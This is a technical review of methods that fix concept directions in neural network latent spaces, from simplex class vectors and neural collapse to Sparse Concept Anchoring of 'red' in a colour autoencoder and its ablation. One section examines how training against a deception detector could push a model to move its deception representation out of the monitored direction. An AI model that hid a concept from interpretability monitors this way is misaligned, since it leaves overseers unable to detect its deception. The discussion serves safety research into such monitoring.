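The ordering penalty can also conflict with the prior. Pettenò, Mezza and Bernardini (2025) encoded and decoded 22,000 test melodies in a companion study, *On the Joint Minimization of Regularization Loss Functions*. With γ = 1, the rank correlation between each coordinate and its attribute in the decoded melody was above 0.99, even for pitch range. But the distribution of each coordinate's values overlapped the prior by only 60 to 79%, so a user who draws values from the prior will often miss the region that real melodies occupy. Reducing γ to 0.001 raised the overlap to between 86 and 99%, but lowered the rank correlations to between 0.53 and 0.66.

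To fix this, they reshape the attribute before training so that its distribution resembles the prior. If an attribute has the values 1, 10 and 100, taking logarithms gives 0, 2.3 and 4.6, and standardising these gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The penalty then pulls the coordinate towards the transformed value. With γ = 1, this kept the rank correlations above 0.99 and raised the overlap with the prior to between 88 and 95%. It also gives the coordinate a known scale, so a user who wants a value of 100 can set the coordinate to 1.22. Pettenò and colleagues trained a separate model for each attribute, so they did not test whether the method works when several correlated attributes share a latent space.

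## Class directions fixed before training in image classifiers

Each output of an image classifier corresponds to a named concept, such as "dog" or "heron". The last layer holds one vector per class, and the predicted class is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with the image's latent vector. Training normally adjusts these class vectors along with the rest of the network. A designer can instead fix them beforehand as anchors, so that the earlier layers learn to align each image's latent vector with the anchor for its class. Because every training image has a class label, a loss that pulls latent vectors towards their anchors can train the network without a separate task loss.

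### Spacing the classes as widely as possible

If we know nothing about which classes are alike, a natural choice is to make the smallest angle between any two class vectors as large as possible. For K unit vectors with an average pairwise cosine of c, the squared length of their sum is

K + K(K − 1)c.

A squared length can't be negative, so c can't fall below −1/(K − 1). The simplex arrangement reaches this limit with the same cosine for every pair:

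wᵢ · wⱼ = −1/(K − 1) for i ≠ j.

*POUR* (2025), which uses this geometry to make networks unlearn, proves that the best arrangement is unique apart from rotations and mirror images.

To build it for three classes, we start with the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and subtract their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), from each. The first axis becomes (0.667, −0.333, −0.333), and scaling it to length one gives (0.816, −0.408, −0.408). Its dot product with the second vector, (−0.408, 0.816, −0.408), is −0.5, so the two are 120 degrees apart, like the three overlapping concepts in the earlier example of superposition. The three vectors sum to zero, so they lie in one plane and two dimensions are enough. In general, K classes need at least K − 1 dimensions.

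The angle between simplex directions shrinks as classes are added, to 96.4 degrees for ten classes and 90.6 degrees for a hundred, so a large simplex is almost the same as a set of perpendicular axes. For a linear layer fitted by least squares to the latent vectors of a frozen network, *An Impossibility Result for ETF Target Geometry* (2026) proves that simplex and perpendicular targets give identical predictions. Switching from perpendicular to simplex targets changes the class scores but never their order. With three classes, for example, each score becomes 1.5 times its old value minus half the sum of all three, so scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.55, −0.2 and −0.35.

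### Neural collapse

Ordinary classifiers, which learn their class directions, also approach the simplex. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training networks after they classified every training image correctly. The latent vectors of each class gathered more tightly around their average. The class averages, measured from the overall average, spread out into a simplex, and the learned class vectors aligned with them. These changes are known as neural collapse.

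Theorists explain it with a simplified model in which each latent vector can take any value up to a maximum length. With equally many examples per class, the loss in this model is lowest when the classes sit at the corners of a simplex. The loss does not determine how the simplex is rotated or which class sits at which corner. Fixing the class vectors in advance should therefore do little harm on balanced data, since it mostly makes choices that training would otherwise make at random.

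Collapse also has a drawback, because it removes differences between images of the same class. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse on the training images did not carry over to test images. In several settings, stronger collapse in training coincided with worse results on test images or on new tasks.

### Pulling images towards fixed prototypes

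Mettes, van der Pol and Snoek (2019), in *Hyperspherical Prototype Networks*, gave each class a fixed unit vector, or prototype, and trained the network to minimise

L = Σ (1 − cos θ)²,

where θ is the angle between an image's latent vector and the prototype of its class. This is the square of the simple attraction term introduced at the start. Squaring makes no difference to the strength of the pull at 60 degrees, but triples it at 120 degrees and makes it about 33 times weaker at 10 degrees. The loss has no repulsion term. An image that reaches its own prototype is automatically far from the others, because the prototypes are already far apart.

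When there are too few dimensions for a simplex, the best arrangement is generally unknown. Mettes and colleagues approximated it by gradient descent, repeatedly moving each prototype away from its nearest neighbour. They used this procedure even when a simplex was possible, and the result wasn't quite a simplex. For 100 classes in 100 dimensions, the cosine was 0.05 between the closest two prototypes and −0.39 between the furthest two, whereas in a simplex it would be −0.01 for every pair.

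On CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy with the prototypes was 65.0% in 100 dimensions, 63.0% in 25 and 51.1% in ten. Perpendicular axes, which need all 100 dimensions, gave 62.1%. On a harder set of 200 classes, the prototypes gave 44.7% and perpendicular axes 33.1%, but with a larger network this gap shrank to about two points. The least-squares result shows that a final linear layer could do equally well with either set of directions on the same frozen latent vectors, so the large gap probably reflects how easily the smaller network trained with each.

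### Rare classes

When some classes have far fewer training images than others, the learned vectors for the small classes can end up close together or even merge, an effect called minority collapse. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, pulls each class vector towards images of its own class and pushes it away from all other images. If the training set contains 5,000 dogs, 50 herons and 50 storks, 50 images pull the heron vector while 5,050, nearly all of them dogs, push it away. The stork vector gets almost the same push, which can drive the two vectors together.

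Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, avoided it by fixing the class vectors as a randomly rotated simplex. They proved that, in the simplified model with free latent vectors, every image's latent vector then aligns with its class vector at the lowest loss, however uneven the class sizes are.

They also replaced cross-entropy. With fixed class vectors, cross-entropy still pushes an image away from the wrong classes as well as pulling it towards the right one. If a photograph of a heron lies near the "dog" vector, most of this force points away from "dog", which is not necessarily towards "heron". The replacement loss keeps only the pull. For latent vectors of length one, it is

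L = ½s(1 − cos θ)²,

where s is the average number of images per class divided by the number in this image's class. If all classes are the same size, this is half the loss that Mettes and colleagues used. If a class has a tenth of the average number of images, each of its images counts ten times as much.

| Training data | Learned class vectors, accuracy (%) | Fixed class vectors, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
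| *Mettes and colleagues* | | |
| CIFAR-100, 500 images per class | 64.4 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 2 to 200 images per class | 44.2 | 46.4 |
| 200 bird species, about 30 images each | 43.1 | 47.3 |
| *Yang and colleagues, cross-entropy for both* | | |
| CIFAR-10, equal classes | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| CIFAR-10, largest class 50 times the smallest | 77.6 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10, largest class 200 times the smallest | 66.8 | 60.4 |
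| *Yang and colleagues, pull-only loss for fixed vectors* | | |
| Uneven version of ImageNet, 90 epochs | 34.6 | 41.8 |
| Uneven version of ImageNet, 180 epochs | 44.3 | 44.7 |

On balanced data, fixing the vectors changes accuracy by about half a point in either direction. On uneven data, it usually helps, but in the most extreme case with cross-entropy it lowered accuracy by more than six points. With the pull-only loss, fixing the vectors raised accuracy in that case.

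The pull-only loss also gives extra weight to rare classes, so its gains do not come only from the fixed vectors. On CIFAR-10, however, it also generally beat learned vectors trained with a class-weighted loss. The ImageNet results suggest that much of the benefit is faster training, since the advantage shrank from 7.2 points to 0.4 when training lasted twice as long. The benefit also depended on the architecture, with DenseNet gaining nothing on CIFAR-100.

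Yang and colleagues found that networks with fixed vectors came closer to neural collapse than networks with learned ones. Because collapse is linked to poor results on new tasks, fixed vectors may make a network's latent space less useful for tasks other than telling the chosen classes apart.

### Setting directions aside for later classes

Some classifiers must learn new classes after their initial training. The usual approach adds a class vector for each new class, and the old class vectors shift as a result. The latent vectors of images from the old classes shift with them, which contributes to forgetting.

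*Class-incremental Learning with Pre-allocated Fixed Classifiers* (Pernici, Bruni and colleagues, 2020) started with a simplex that had more corners than classes and assigned the spare corners to new classes as they arrived. The vectors for the spare corners are part of the loss from the beginning, so the network learns to keep early images away from them. A two-dimensional demonstration began with three handwritten digits and added two more, one at a time. Each addition rearranged the existing clusters unpredictably when the vectors were learned, but the clusters stayed in place when the vectors were fixed.

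A large reserve only slightly reduces the angle between classes. Ten classes are 96.4 degrees apart on a simplex with ten corners and 90.06 degrees apart on one with 1,000. However, the larger simplex needs 999 dimensions instead of nine. Pernici and colleagues varied the size of the reserve on CIFAR-100. They introduced the classes in five groups of 20 and kept 5,600 old images for rehearsal.

| Class vectors available from the start | Learned vectors, accuracy (%) | Fixed simplex, accuracy (%) |
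|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.8 | 51.8 |
| 200 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| 500 | 49.2 | 51.3 |
| 1,000 | 48.6 | 51.4 |

With no spare vectors, the two methods were equally accurate here, and they were close in most other tests. The main exception was a task that rearranged the pixels differently for each new group of digits. With only 100 images kept for rehearsal, accuracy on that task was 81.4% with the fixed simplex and 64.2% with learned vectors.

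Fixing the class vectors does not by itself prevent forgetting, because the layers that turn images into latent vectors still change. On CIFAR-10, both methods scored about 32% with 100 stored images for rehearsal and about 67% with 1,100, so the number of stored images mattered far more than the type of class vector.

### Comparing latent vectors after retraining

Image search systems store a latent vector for every picture in a gallery, then look for the stored vectors closest to that of a new query. If the owner retrains the network, the old and new vectors may no longer be comparable, in which case the system must process the whole gallery again. Neural collapse doesn't prevent this, because two networks can each reach a perfect simplex but with different rotations, so that the direction for "dog" in one doesn't match the direction for "dog" in the other (*Hyperspherical Simplex Representations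 for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*, 2026).

Training both networks with the same fixed class vectors removes this difference. *CoReS* (2021) used this approach, with some vectors reserved for classes that a later version of the network would add. Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2026), in *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need*, prove that it works on average, using a standard definition of compatibility with two conditions:

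- For two images of the same class, the distance between one's old vector and the other's new vector is no greater than the distance between their old vectors.
- For two images of different classes, it is no smaller.

A simplified calculation shows why both conditions hold. Suppose all latent vectors have length one and scatter evenly around their class vector, with an average cosine to it of 0.8 in the old network and 0.9 in the new one. Two old vectors of the same class then have an expected cosine of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while an old and a new one have 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the old and new vectors are closer. For two different classes in a simplex of three, we multiply these values by −0.5, the cosine between the class vectors. The expected cosine is then −0.32 for two old vectors and −0.36 for an old and a new one, so the old and new vectors are further apart.

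The second condition depends on the angle between the classes. If two class vectors had a cosine of 0.3, images of different classes would move closer together, with their expected cosine rising from 0.19 to 0.22. The proof also assumes that clusters become tighter with each update. If the average cosine in the new network were 0.7 instead of 0.9, both conditions would fail. An update that makes the network worse at its old classes could therefore break compatibility even though the class vectors stay fixed.

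An earlier paper, *Stationary Representations* (2024), established only the first condition. It measured straight-line distance between points in balls around the class vectors, while Biondi and colleagues use cosine distance between unit vectors.

Fixed class vectors keep the average position of each class in place, but not the positions of individual images within it. Two photographs of different dogs could swap places in the "dog" cluster without affecting the average or the predictions. So when Biondi and colleagues update an existing network, they add a second loss term that keeps each image's new vector closer to its own old vector than to those of other images. Fixed class vectors alone let a researcher read "dog" along the same direction after retraining, but they don't guarantee that a direction for "wet fur" within that cluster stays the same.

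### When training struggles to reach the chosen directions

The symmetry argument at the start showed that a good solution can exist at any rotation, but training may not find it. Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2024), in *Guiding Neural Collapse*, tested this by comparing learned class vectors, a fixed simplex, and a simplex rotated at every step to match the current class averages as closely as possible, with a small penalty on sudden turns. The table gives median test accuracy over five runs of 200 epochs.

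| Images and network | Learned (%) | Fixed simplex (%) | Nearest simplex (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 90.3 | 72.5 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 51.3 | 48.0 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG13 | 67.5 | 62.8 | 67.1 |
| STL-10, ResNet50 | 63.6 | 64.3 | 62.8 |
| STL-10, VGG13 | 81.6 | 79.5 | 79.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 60.0 | 61.5 | 65.4 |

The fixed and nearest simplexes have the same shape, so the differences between their columns come from the choice of rotation. The largest gap, on CIFAR-10 with VGG13, arose because some runs with the fixed simplex got stuck during training. Test accuracy for the fixed simplex ranged from 56.9% to 90.5% between runs, and training accuracy from 59.6% to 99.1%. On CIFAR-100, the fixed simplex was consistently worse, by three to five points.

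On ImageNet, the fixed simplex instead did better than learned vectors, but the learned vectors had not finished training. Markou and colleagues cite an earlier result in which learned vectors reached 65.5% after 350 epochs, the same level that the nearest simplex reached much sooner.

Rotating the simplex during training avoids most of the drawbacks, but the designer no longer chooses each class's direction. For a single finished network, the designer can restore that choice by rotating the latent space after training. Choosing the rotation in advance is more useful when several versions of a network must share it, or when new classes will be added later.

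### Which class gets which direction

In an exact simplex, every pair of classes is equally far apart, so swapping two labels doesn't change the angles between classes. The drawback is that "cat" must be as far from "dog" as from "plane". With fewer than K − 1 dimensions, some directions are closer together than others, so the angle between two classes depends on which directions they are assigned. If ten classes are spaced evenly around a circle, each is 36 degrees from its neighbours and 180 degrees from the class opposite. A random assignment could put "deer" and "horse" on opposite sides, although their images share many features.

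Li, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Supervised Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Recognition*, tested widely spaced target directions, computed before training, on a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes of uneven size. They did not decide in advance which class would get which target. During training, they kept a running average of each class's latent vectors and, after every step, matched classes to targets to minimise the total distance between averages and targets. A loss term then pulled each image's latent vector towards its class's current target. On this dataset, the matching began only halfway through training, when the network had already grouped similar classes.

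| Targets | Accuracy (%) | Distance in meaning to the ten nearest classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 7.31 |
| Random assignment, fixed from the start | 50.8 | 7.81 |
| Matched during training | 52.4 | 7.14 |

The last column counts the steps between classes in WordNet's tree of categories, so a lower number means that neighbouring classes are more alike. Matched targets were better than no targets, but randomly assigned targets were worse. As the last two rows show, random assignment was 1.6 points worse than matched assignment in this experiment. Li and colleagues also note that their method requires knowing the number of classes in advance.

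When classes are matched to directions during training, the designer knows the available directions but not which one each class will get. Mettes and colleagues let the designer determine both the directions and their assignment to classes by using word embeddings of the class names. Using the embeddings themselves as prototypes gave an accuracy of 57.6% on CIFAR-100 in 100 dimensions, compared with 65.0% for evenly spaced prototypes. Some names had very similar embeddings, and the closest pair had a cosine similarity of 0.74.

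Using only the order of the similarities worked better. If the embedding of "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "plane", an extra term in the placement procedure pushes the prototypes towards the same order, while the original term keeps them apart. The extra term raised accuracy from 28.7% to 37.0% with five dimensions and from 51.1% to 57.0% with ten. With 100 dimensions, where there was enough room to separate all the classes, it lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 63.8%.

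## Anchoring the colour red in an autoencoder with few labels

Image classifiers with fixed class directions use a label for every training image. A developer who wants to place a concept such as deception in a language model will probably have labels for only a small part of the training text. Sparse Concept Anchoring (Fraser and Wielopolski, posted December 2025, presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop) needs labels on fewer than 0.1% of training samples for each concept. Training determines where all other concepts go. The experiments anchor "red" in a small autoencoder for colours. Colours are a convenient test because the similarity between two of them is easy to calculate.

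### An autoencoder with latent vectors of length one

Each input is a colour written as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1, so pure red is (1, 0, 0) and yellow is (1, 1, 0). The encoder passes these numbers through a hidden layer of 16 units and produces a vector of four numbers. The network then divides this vector by its length, which turns (3, 0, 4, 0) into (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0). The decoder rebuilds the colour from the result, using another hidden layer of 16 units. The task loss is the squared distance between the original colour and the rebuilt one. The network has 263 weights and biases in total.

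Fixing a vector's length removes one degree of freedom. Unit vectors in three dimensions form the surface of a ball, where two numbers specify a position, but a colour needs three. Unit vectors in four dimensions have three degrees of freedom, which is just enough.

The rotation symmetry described at the start holds exactly here because the encoder ends with a linear step, the decoder begins with one, and a rotation doesn't change a vector's length.

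Most of the penalties depend on angles, so Fraser and Wielopolski apply them after the division by length. *Experiment 2.4*, one of the paper's notebooks of code and results, states the hope that this order would improve reconstruction and make the latent space more regular.

### Keeping the colours apart

Unit vectors can still crowd into a small region. To spread them out, Fraser and Wielopolski add a penalty for every pair of samples in a training batch of 64:

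(zᵢ · zⱼ)¹⁰⁰.

Because of the exponent, the term separates colours that nearly coincide and has almost no effect on the rest of the arrangement. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99, about 8 degrees apart, have a penalty of 0.37. At 0.9, or 26 degrees, the penalty is 0.00003, roughly 14,000 times smaller.

Since 100 is even, the formula penalises exactly opposite vectors as much as identical ones. *Experiment 2.4.1*, the notebook for the four-dimensional model, turns on a "shift" setting that does not appear in the formula and may change this.

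The separation term uses only dot products, so, like the task loss, it doesn't determine the orientation of the latent space. The concept terms have to set it.

### Attraction for labelled samples, repulsion for all

Fraser and Wielopolski trained two kinds of model. The first has four dimensions and uses only attraction. The second has five dimensions, adds repulsion, and reserves the first axis for red. Both anchor red at the positive end of the first axis, so the cosine similarity with the anchor is the latent vector's first entry, z₁.

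| Term | Penalty | Samples it applies to | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1 − z₁ | Labelled "red" | Both |
| Subspace | z₃² + z₄² | Labelled "vibrant" | Four dimensions |
| Anti-subspace | z₁² | All | Five dimensions |
| Anti-anchor | max(0, −z₁) | All | Five dimensions |

The subspace term pulls bright, saturated colours towards the plane of the first two axes. A vector at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a penalty of 0.5, while points on the unit circle in that plane, such as (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), have none. This suits hue, which runs in a loop from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red, so no single direction can represent it. The hues formed a colour wheel around the circle. The anchor determines where red lies on the wheel, but no term determines whether yellow comes next clockwise or anticlockwise. The vibrant labels mainly make the latent space easier to read, and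 a model with only the red anchor also put red in the right place.

On a colour wheel, cyan is opposite red. Anchoring red at (1, 0, 0, 0) therefore tends to put cyan near (−1, 0, 0, 0), although no label or penalty refers to cyan. The first axis then represents both colours, so deleting it would impair the reconstruction of cyan as well as red.

The two repulsion terms in the five-dimensional model address this problem. The anti-subspace term pushes every colour's first entry towards zero from either side, but the push weakens close to zero. At z₁ = −0.1 its strength is only 0.2, while the anti-anchor term pushes with a strength of 1 at any negative value. Together they clear the negative half of the axis more thoroughly than the positive half, where red belongs.

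Reserving the axis also required a larger network. *Experiment 2.9* reports that deleting the axis in a previous model removed far more than red, perhaps because the architecture could not satisfy so many constraints at once. The solution was to add a fifth dimension and more layers, so that the network could bend the latent space into a flat base with the reds protruding from it. The extra dimension was probably needed because the non-red colours need three degrees of freedom. If they all had z₁ = 0 in a four-dimensional model, they would have only three entries left, and unit vectors with three entries have only two degrees of freedom, whereas five dimensions leave them four entries and so three degrees of freedom.

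### How much supervision 83 labels provide

The labels are deliberately incomplete and imprecise, to imitate automatic labelling of web text. Each time the program draws a colour with amounts r, g and b, it attaches the label "red" with probability

0.08 · [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸.

For pure red, the bracketed term is 1, so it gets the label 8% of the time. For orange, at (1, 0.5, 0), the term is 0.75, and 0.75⁸ is about 0.1, so the probability is 0.8%. The same colour can be labelled in one batch but not in the next.

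The training set is a grid of 512 colours, with eight levels of each primary colour. During training the program makes 96,064 random draws from this grid, so each colour comes up about 188 times. Multiplying this number by the label probability gives the expected number of labels for each colour.

| Colour (r, g, b) | Chance of the label per draw | Expected labels in a run |
|---|---|---|
| Pure red (1, 0, 0) | 8% | 15 |
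| (1, 1/7, 0) | 4.4% | 8.3 |
| (6/7, 0, 0) | 2.3% | 4.4 |
| (1, 3/7, 0) | 1.2% | 2.2 |
| Yellow (1, 1, 0) | 0.03% | 0.06 |
| All 512 colours | 0.09% on average | 86 |

Fraser and Wielopolski report 83 ± 8 labels per run. *Experiment 2.9.1*, the notebook for the five-dimensional model, gives a range of 68 to 98 over 60 runs. The average may be slightly below the predicted 86 because every penalty had zero weight in the last 75 of the 1,500 training steps. Leaving out those steps lowers the prediction to 82, and *Experiment 2.4.1* reports an average of 82.2. The same correction predicts 108.5 "vibrant" labels, and the reported average is 108.0.

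In a typical run, these 83 labels fall on about 30 different colours. Pure red should receive about 15 of them, and the seven reddest colours on the grid should receive more than half. The labels therefore cover 0.09% of the draws but about 6% of the distinct colours. In a large body of text, where few passages repeat, 83 labels would mark about 83 different passages, each of which the model might see only once. We therefore can't infer from the colour experiment what fraction of a text collection would need labels. Fraser and Wielopolski expect the fraction to rise for concepts with more complicated shapes in latent space.

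The labelling errors are also mild. Most are omissions, since pure red goes unlabelled in 92% of draws. When another colour gets the label, it is nearly always a close neighbour of red. By the formula's measure of redness, about 98% of labels go to colours redder than yellow, and blue never gets one. An automatic classifier for deception would make worse mistakes, such as flagging a novel about a con artist or missing one kind of lie entirely. Fraser and Wielopolski take their results as evidence that the method tolerates noisy labels, but they tested almost no labels on unrelated examples.

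The way the program averages the anchor penalty may help explain why so few labels suffice. Only about one batch in 18 contains a sample with the red label. The code in *Experiment 1.7*, an exploratory notebook from 2025, averages the penalty over the labelled samples only, so a single labelled red gets the penalty's full weight. Averaging over all 64 samples in the batch would divide that weight by 64. If the published models use the same rule, each label has far more influence than an ordinary sample.

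The placement was accurate. In the four-dimensional model, the anchor penalty on validation data averaged 0.0029 over 60 runs, or about 4 degrees from the anchor, and the worst run was about 7 degrees away. The five-dimensional model averaged 0.0012, or just under 3 degrees, but its worst run was 14 degrees away. Anchoring did not noticeably worsen reconstruction. Even the worst four-dimensional run had a validation loss of about 0.0001, so a typical error was at most 1% of a colour channel's range.

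### Changing the weights during training

Attraction and repulsion can conflict because both act on labelled reds. If the anchor and anti-subspace terms have equal weights, their sum for a labelled red is proportional to

(1 − z₁) + z₁².

The sum of the attraction and repulsion terms is lowest at z₁ = 0.5, so these two terms alone would hold red 60 degrees from its anchor. Red can reach the anchor only if the attraction has at least twice the weight of the repulsion. But if the repulsion is weak from the start, other colours may occupy the axis before red does.

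Fraser and Wielopolski resolve the conflict by changing the penalty weights during training. In the five-dimensional model, strong repulsion first clears the axis. Around step 200 of 1,500, the anchor term becomes dominant and pulls red into the cleared space. The anti-subspace weight falls to nearly zero by step 750. The four-dimensional model has nothing to clear. Its subspace weight stays high so that the colour wheel can form, and its anchor weight peaks in the middle of training, when it turns the wheel until red points in the intended direction. From step 1,425, each model trains on reconstruction alone.

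Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed weights that worked well in any of their experiments, so they set the schedules by hand while watching animations of the latent space. In the five-dimensional model, the schedule for the anchor and the two repulsion terms has ten pairs of a step and a weight, which is manageable for one concept in a network that trains in a minute or two. A large language model takes too much compute to train repeatedly while someone adjusts a schedule, and each additional anchor would need its own weights. Fraser and Wielopolski list competition between many anchors as an open problem.

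### What the exploratory experiments in 2025 did differently

Fraser's first attempts in 2025 varied the training data instead of the penalties. Fraser trained the network on six colours (red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta), then added all the hues, and finally the darker and paler colours. Once the six colours had formed a wheel, a penalty held them in place. In about a quarter of runs the latent space was "crumpled", with colours in the wrong order. New colours also had to be introduced gently to avoid distorting the space.

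*Experiment 1.7* dropped this curriculum. The network trained on the full range of colours from the first step, and labels determined which samples each penalty applied to. Fraser had predicted that this would work better, and it did. The latent space formed a smooth sphere across different random starts. With only red anchored and the vibrant colours drawn to a plane, the other primary and secondary colours ended up evenly spaced around the circle.

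This version was otherwise cruder than the published one. It labelled pure red half the time instead of 8% of the time. The anchor term used straight-line distance instead of the angle, and a penalty of (length − 1)² encouraged unit length without guaranteeing it. This version also had no terms to reserve an axis for red.

In an even earlier version, two reasonable penalties worked against each other. To stop the colours from clustering, Fraser added a penalty of 1/d² for two vectors a distance d apart. This penalty pushes the vectors apart in a straight line. For unit vectors 60 degrees apart, half the push points outwards, off the sphere, and the unit-length penalty has to pull them back. The 1/d² penalty also grows without limit as two vectors approach each other, reaching 10,000 at a distance of 0.01. With only six colours in the data, the total loss rose from about 1 to nearly 10,000.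 A penalty on cosine similarity solved the problem because it moves vectors along the sphere without changing their length. The separation term in the published method is a sharper version of this penalty, with an exponent of 100 instead of 10.

Fraser also compared gradual and abrupt changes in the weights and found almost no difference in the final latent space. A schedule therefore needs suitable weights at suitable times, but not smooth transitions.

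### The argument for placing concepts early

Fraser and Wielopolski justify placing concepts during training partly by citing Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019), who report that networks lose plasticity early in training. Connections that form during this critical period are difficult to change afterwards. If a concept becomes entangled with others during that time, a later method may be unable to separate them cleanly, so it would be better to give the concept its own place early in training.

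The crumpled colour wheels fit this account. Networks that had adapted to six colours often failed to rearrange their representations when the other colours were added, even though the same architecture could represent all the colours well. However, this is evidence about the order of the training data, not about the timing of a penalty, which the argument for anchoring depends on.

The evidence from the schedules is mixed on that point. In the four-dimensional model, the anchor's weight peaks halfway through training, after the wheel has formed, yet the anchor still brings red to within a few degrees of its target. The rotation symmetry would lead us to expect this, because the network can turn a finished wheel without reorganising it.

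Reserving an axis is different, because no rotation can remove cyan from red's axis if the two colours lie opposite each other. The network has to bend its latent space, and early training may well be the best time for that. The five-dimensional schedule follows this reasoning by starting with repulsion, but showing that the early start matters would require comparing early and late repulsion.

Researchers at Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and only a small subset of them related to safety. Fraser and Wielopolski also infer from this that anchoring a handful of concepts should leave a large model's general abilities intact. This is plausible for the anchors themselves, since a few directions take up very little of a large space. However, the separation term and the unit length apply to every sample, so anchoring fewer concepts does not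 reduce their effect on the model.

### Could training on latent vectors teach a network to hide a concept?

Many safety researchers object to training a model on the internal signals they use to monitor it. Suppose a developer has a detector that measures deception along one direction, and penalises the model whenever the detector responds. Training can lower the penalty by making the model less deceptive, or by moving its representation of deception to another direction, which the detector doesn't measure. In the second case, the model would still be deceptive, but the detector would no longer flag it. The leakage in GN-GloVe was a mild form of this problem.

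Fraser has replied that Sparse Concept Anchoring does not pressure the network to hide anything, because no term penalises it for representing red. The training signal only specifies the position for red if the network represents it, and the interventions that remove red come after training. Fraser also expects anchoring to help a network learn the concept, although that is still a hypothesis.

This reply is sound for the four-dimensional model. The anchor term penalises a labelled red that lies away from its anchor, but the network can lower the penalty only by moving red towards the place where the designer will look for it. A detector penalty, by contrast, rewards moving red away from that place.

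The five-dimensional model is a harder case because the repulsion terms ignore the labels. Pure red lacks its label in 92% of draws, and in those draws the anti-subspace term penalises its component on the axis reserved for red. The reconstruction loss still requires the network to distinguish red from other colours. Together, the two losses favour representing red off that axis, which is the kind of pressure the objection describes.

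Whether this pressure wins depends on the weights. Consider pure red under the anchor and anti-subspace terms alone, with equal weights. If both penalties are averaged over the whole batch, the attraction acts in only 8% of draws, and the average penalty is proportional to

0.08 · (1 − z₁) + z₁².

The minimum is at z₁ = 0.04, so red would end up almost perpendicular to its anchor. Averaging the anchor penalty over labelled samples only, as in *Experiment 1.7*, makes a labelled red count 64 times as much when it is the only labelled sample in its batch. This raises the factor from 0.08 to 5.12 and moves the minimum to z₁ = 1, exactly on the anchor.

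In the published runs, the anchor affected red's final position more than the anti-subspace term, which the schedule had almost removed by the halfway point. Red finished about 3 degrees from its anchor on average. Because the vectors have unit length, this leaves little room in the other entries for hidden information about pure red. A vector exactly on the anchor is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and at 3 degrees the other four entries have a combined length of only 0.05. Word vectors in GN-GloVe had no such limit on their other coordinates. Colours such as orange and dark red have large components outside the axis, and these could still indicate how red they are. The axis-deletion experiments test how much of that information the decoder can use.

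Fraser's reply is therefore too broad, because the version with repulsion penalises red on its own axis for part of training. A designer could avoid this by exempting likely examples of the concept from the repulsion, but would first have to find the unlabelled ones. The risk is also greater in a transformer than in this autoencoder, where all information about a colour must pass through one small layer. Fraser and Wielopolski note that a transformer's residual connections might let a concept bypass the anchored layer.

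## Suppressing and deleting the anchored colour

Once red has a known direction in the latent space, a developer can remove it without searching for it first. Fraser and Wielopolski tried three ways to do this in their colour autoencoder. Two change the latent vector while the network runs, and the third permanently changes the weights. They worked with both the four-dimensional "anchored" model, trained with attraction only, and the five-dimensional "isolated" model, whose training also repels other colours from red's axis. They measured damage as the squared difference between the original colour and the rebuilt one, averaged over the red, green and blue channels.

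### Subtracting, rotating and zeroing

Suppression subtracts a latent vector's component along red's anchor v:

z′ = z − (z · v)v.

Suppose the encoder produces (3, 4, 0, 0) for orange. Dividing by the length gives z = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), and suppression turns this into (0, 0.8, 0, 0). A vector exactly on the anchor becomes (0, 0, 0, 0). The decoder was trained only on vectors of length one, so these shorter vectors are unlike its training inputs.

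In the experiments, suppression acts only on vectors within 90 degrees of red and leaves negative components alone. It can also be gradual. The strength of the subtraction is then zero for similarities to red below a threshold a, and above it equals

b · ((z · v − a) / (1 − a))ᵖ.

With a = 0.5, b = 1 and p = 1, a vector with a similarity of 0.8 loses 60% of its red component, and a vector with a similarity of 0.4 loses nothing.

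The second intervention, which Fraser and Wielopolski call repulsion, rotates the vector away from red and keeps its length at one. Unlike the repulsion terms in the training loss, it acts on a finished network. The new vector is

z′ = m · v + √(1 − m²) · u,

where m is the chosen new similarity to red and u is the unit vector along the part of z perpendicular to v. *Experiment 2.4.1* used m = cos 89°, or about 0.017, for every vector within 90 degrees of red. Orange then moves to (0.017, 0.9998, 0, 0), next to whatever colour lies on the second axis.

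Weight ablation sets to zero the encoder weights and bias that write the first latent entry, and the decoder weights that read it:

W_enc[1, :] = 0, b_enc[1] = 0, W_dec[:, 1] = 0.

Ablation deletes weights so that the first coordinate is zero before the network divides the vector by its length. Orange goes from (3, 4, 0, 0) to (0, 4, 0, 0), and the division then makes it (0, 1, 0, 0). Suppression acts after the division and leaves orange at (0, 0.8, 0, 0). Ablation is preferable mainly because anyone who runs a published model can skip a suppression step but can't use deleted weights.

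### The expected error for red

If red sits exactly on its anchor, suppression gives the decoder a vector of zeros, and the output depends only on the decoder's biases. Fraser and Wielopolski assume that these produce middle grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The error for pure red, (1, 0, 0), is then

⅓ · [(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²] = ¼.

For ablation, red is assumed to end up in a random direction and decode as a random colour, with each channel spread evenly between 0 and 1. Over that range, x² and (1 − x)² both average ⅓, so the expected squared error is ⅓ for each channel and for the colour as a whole.

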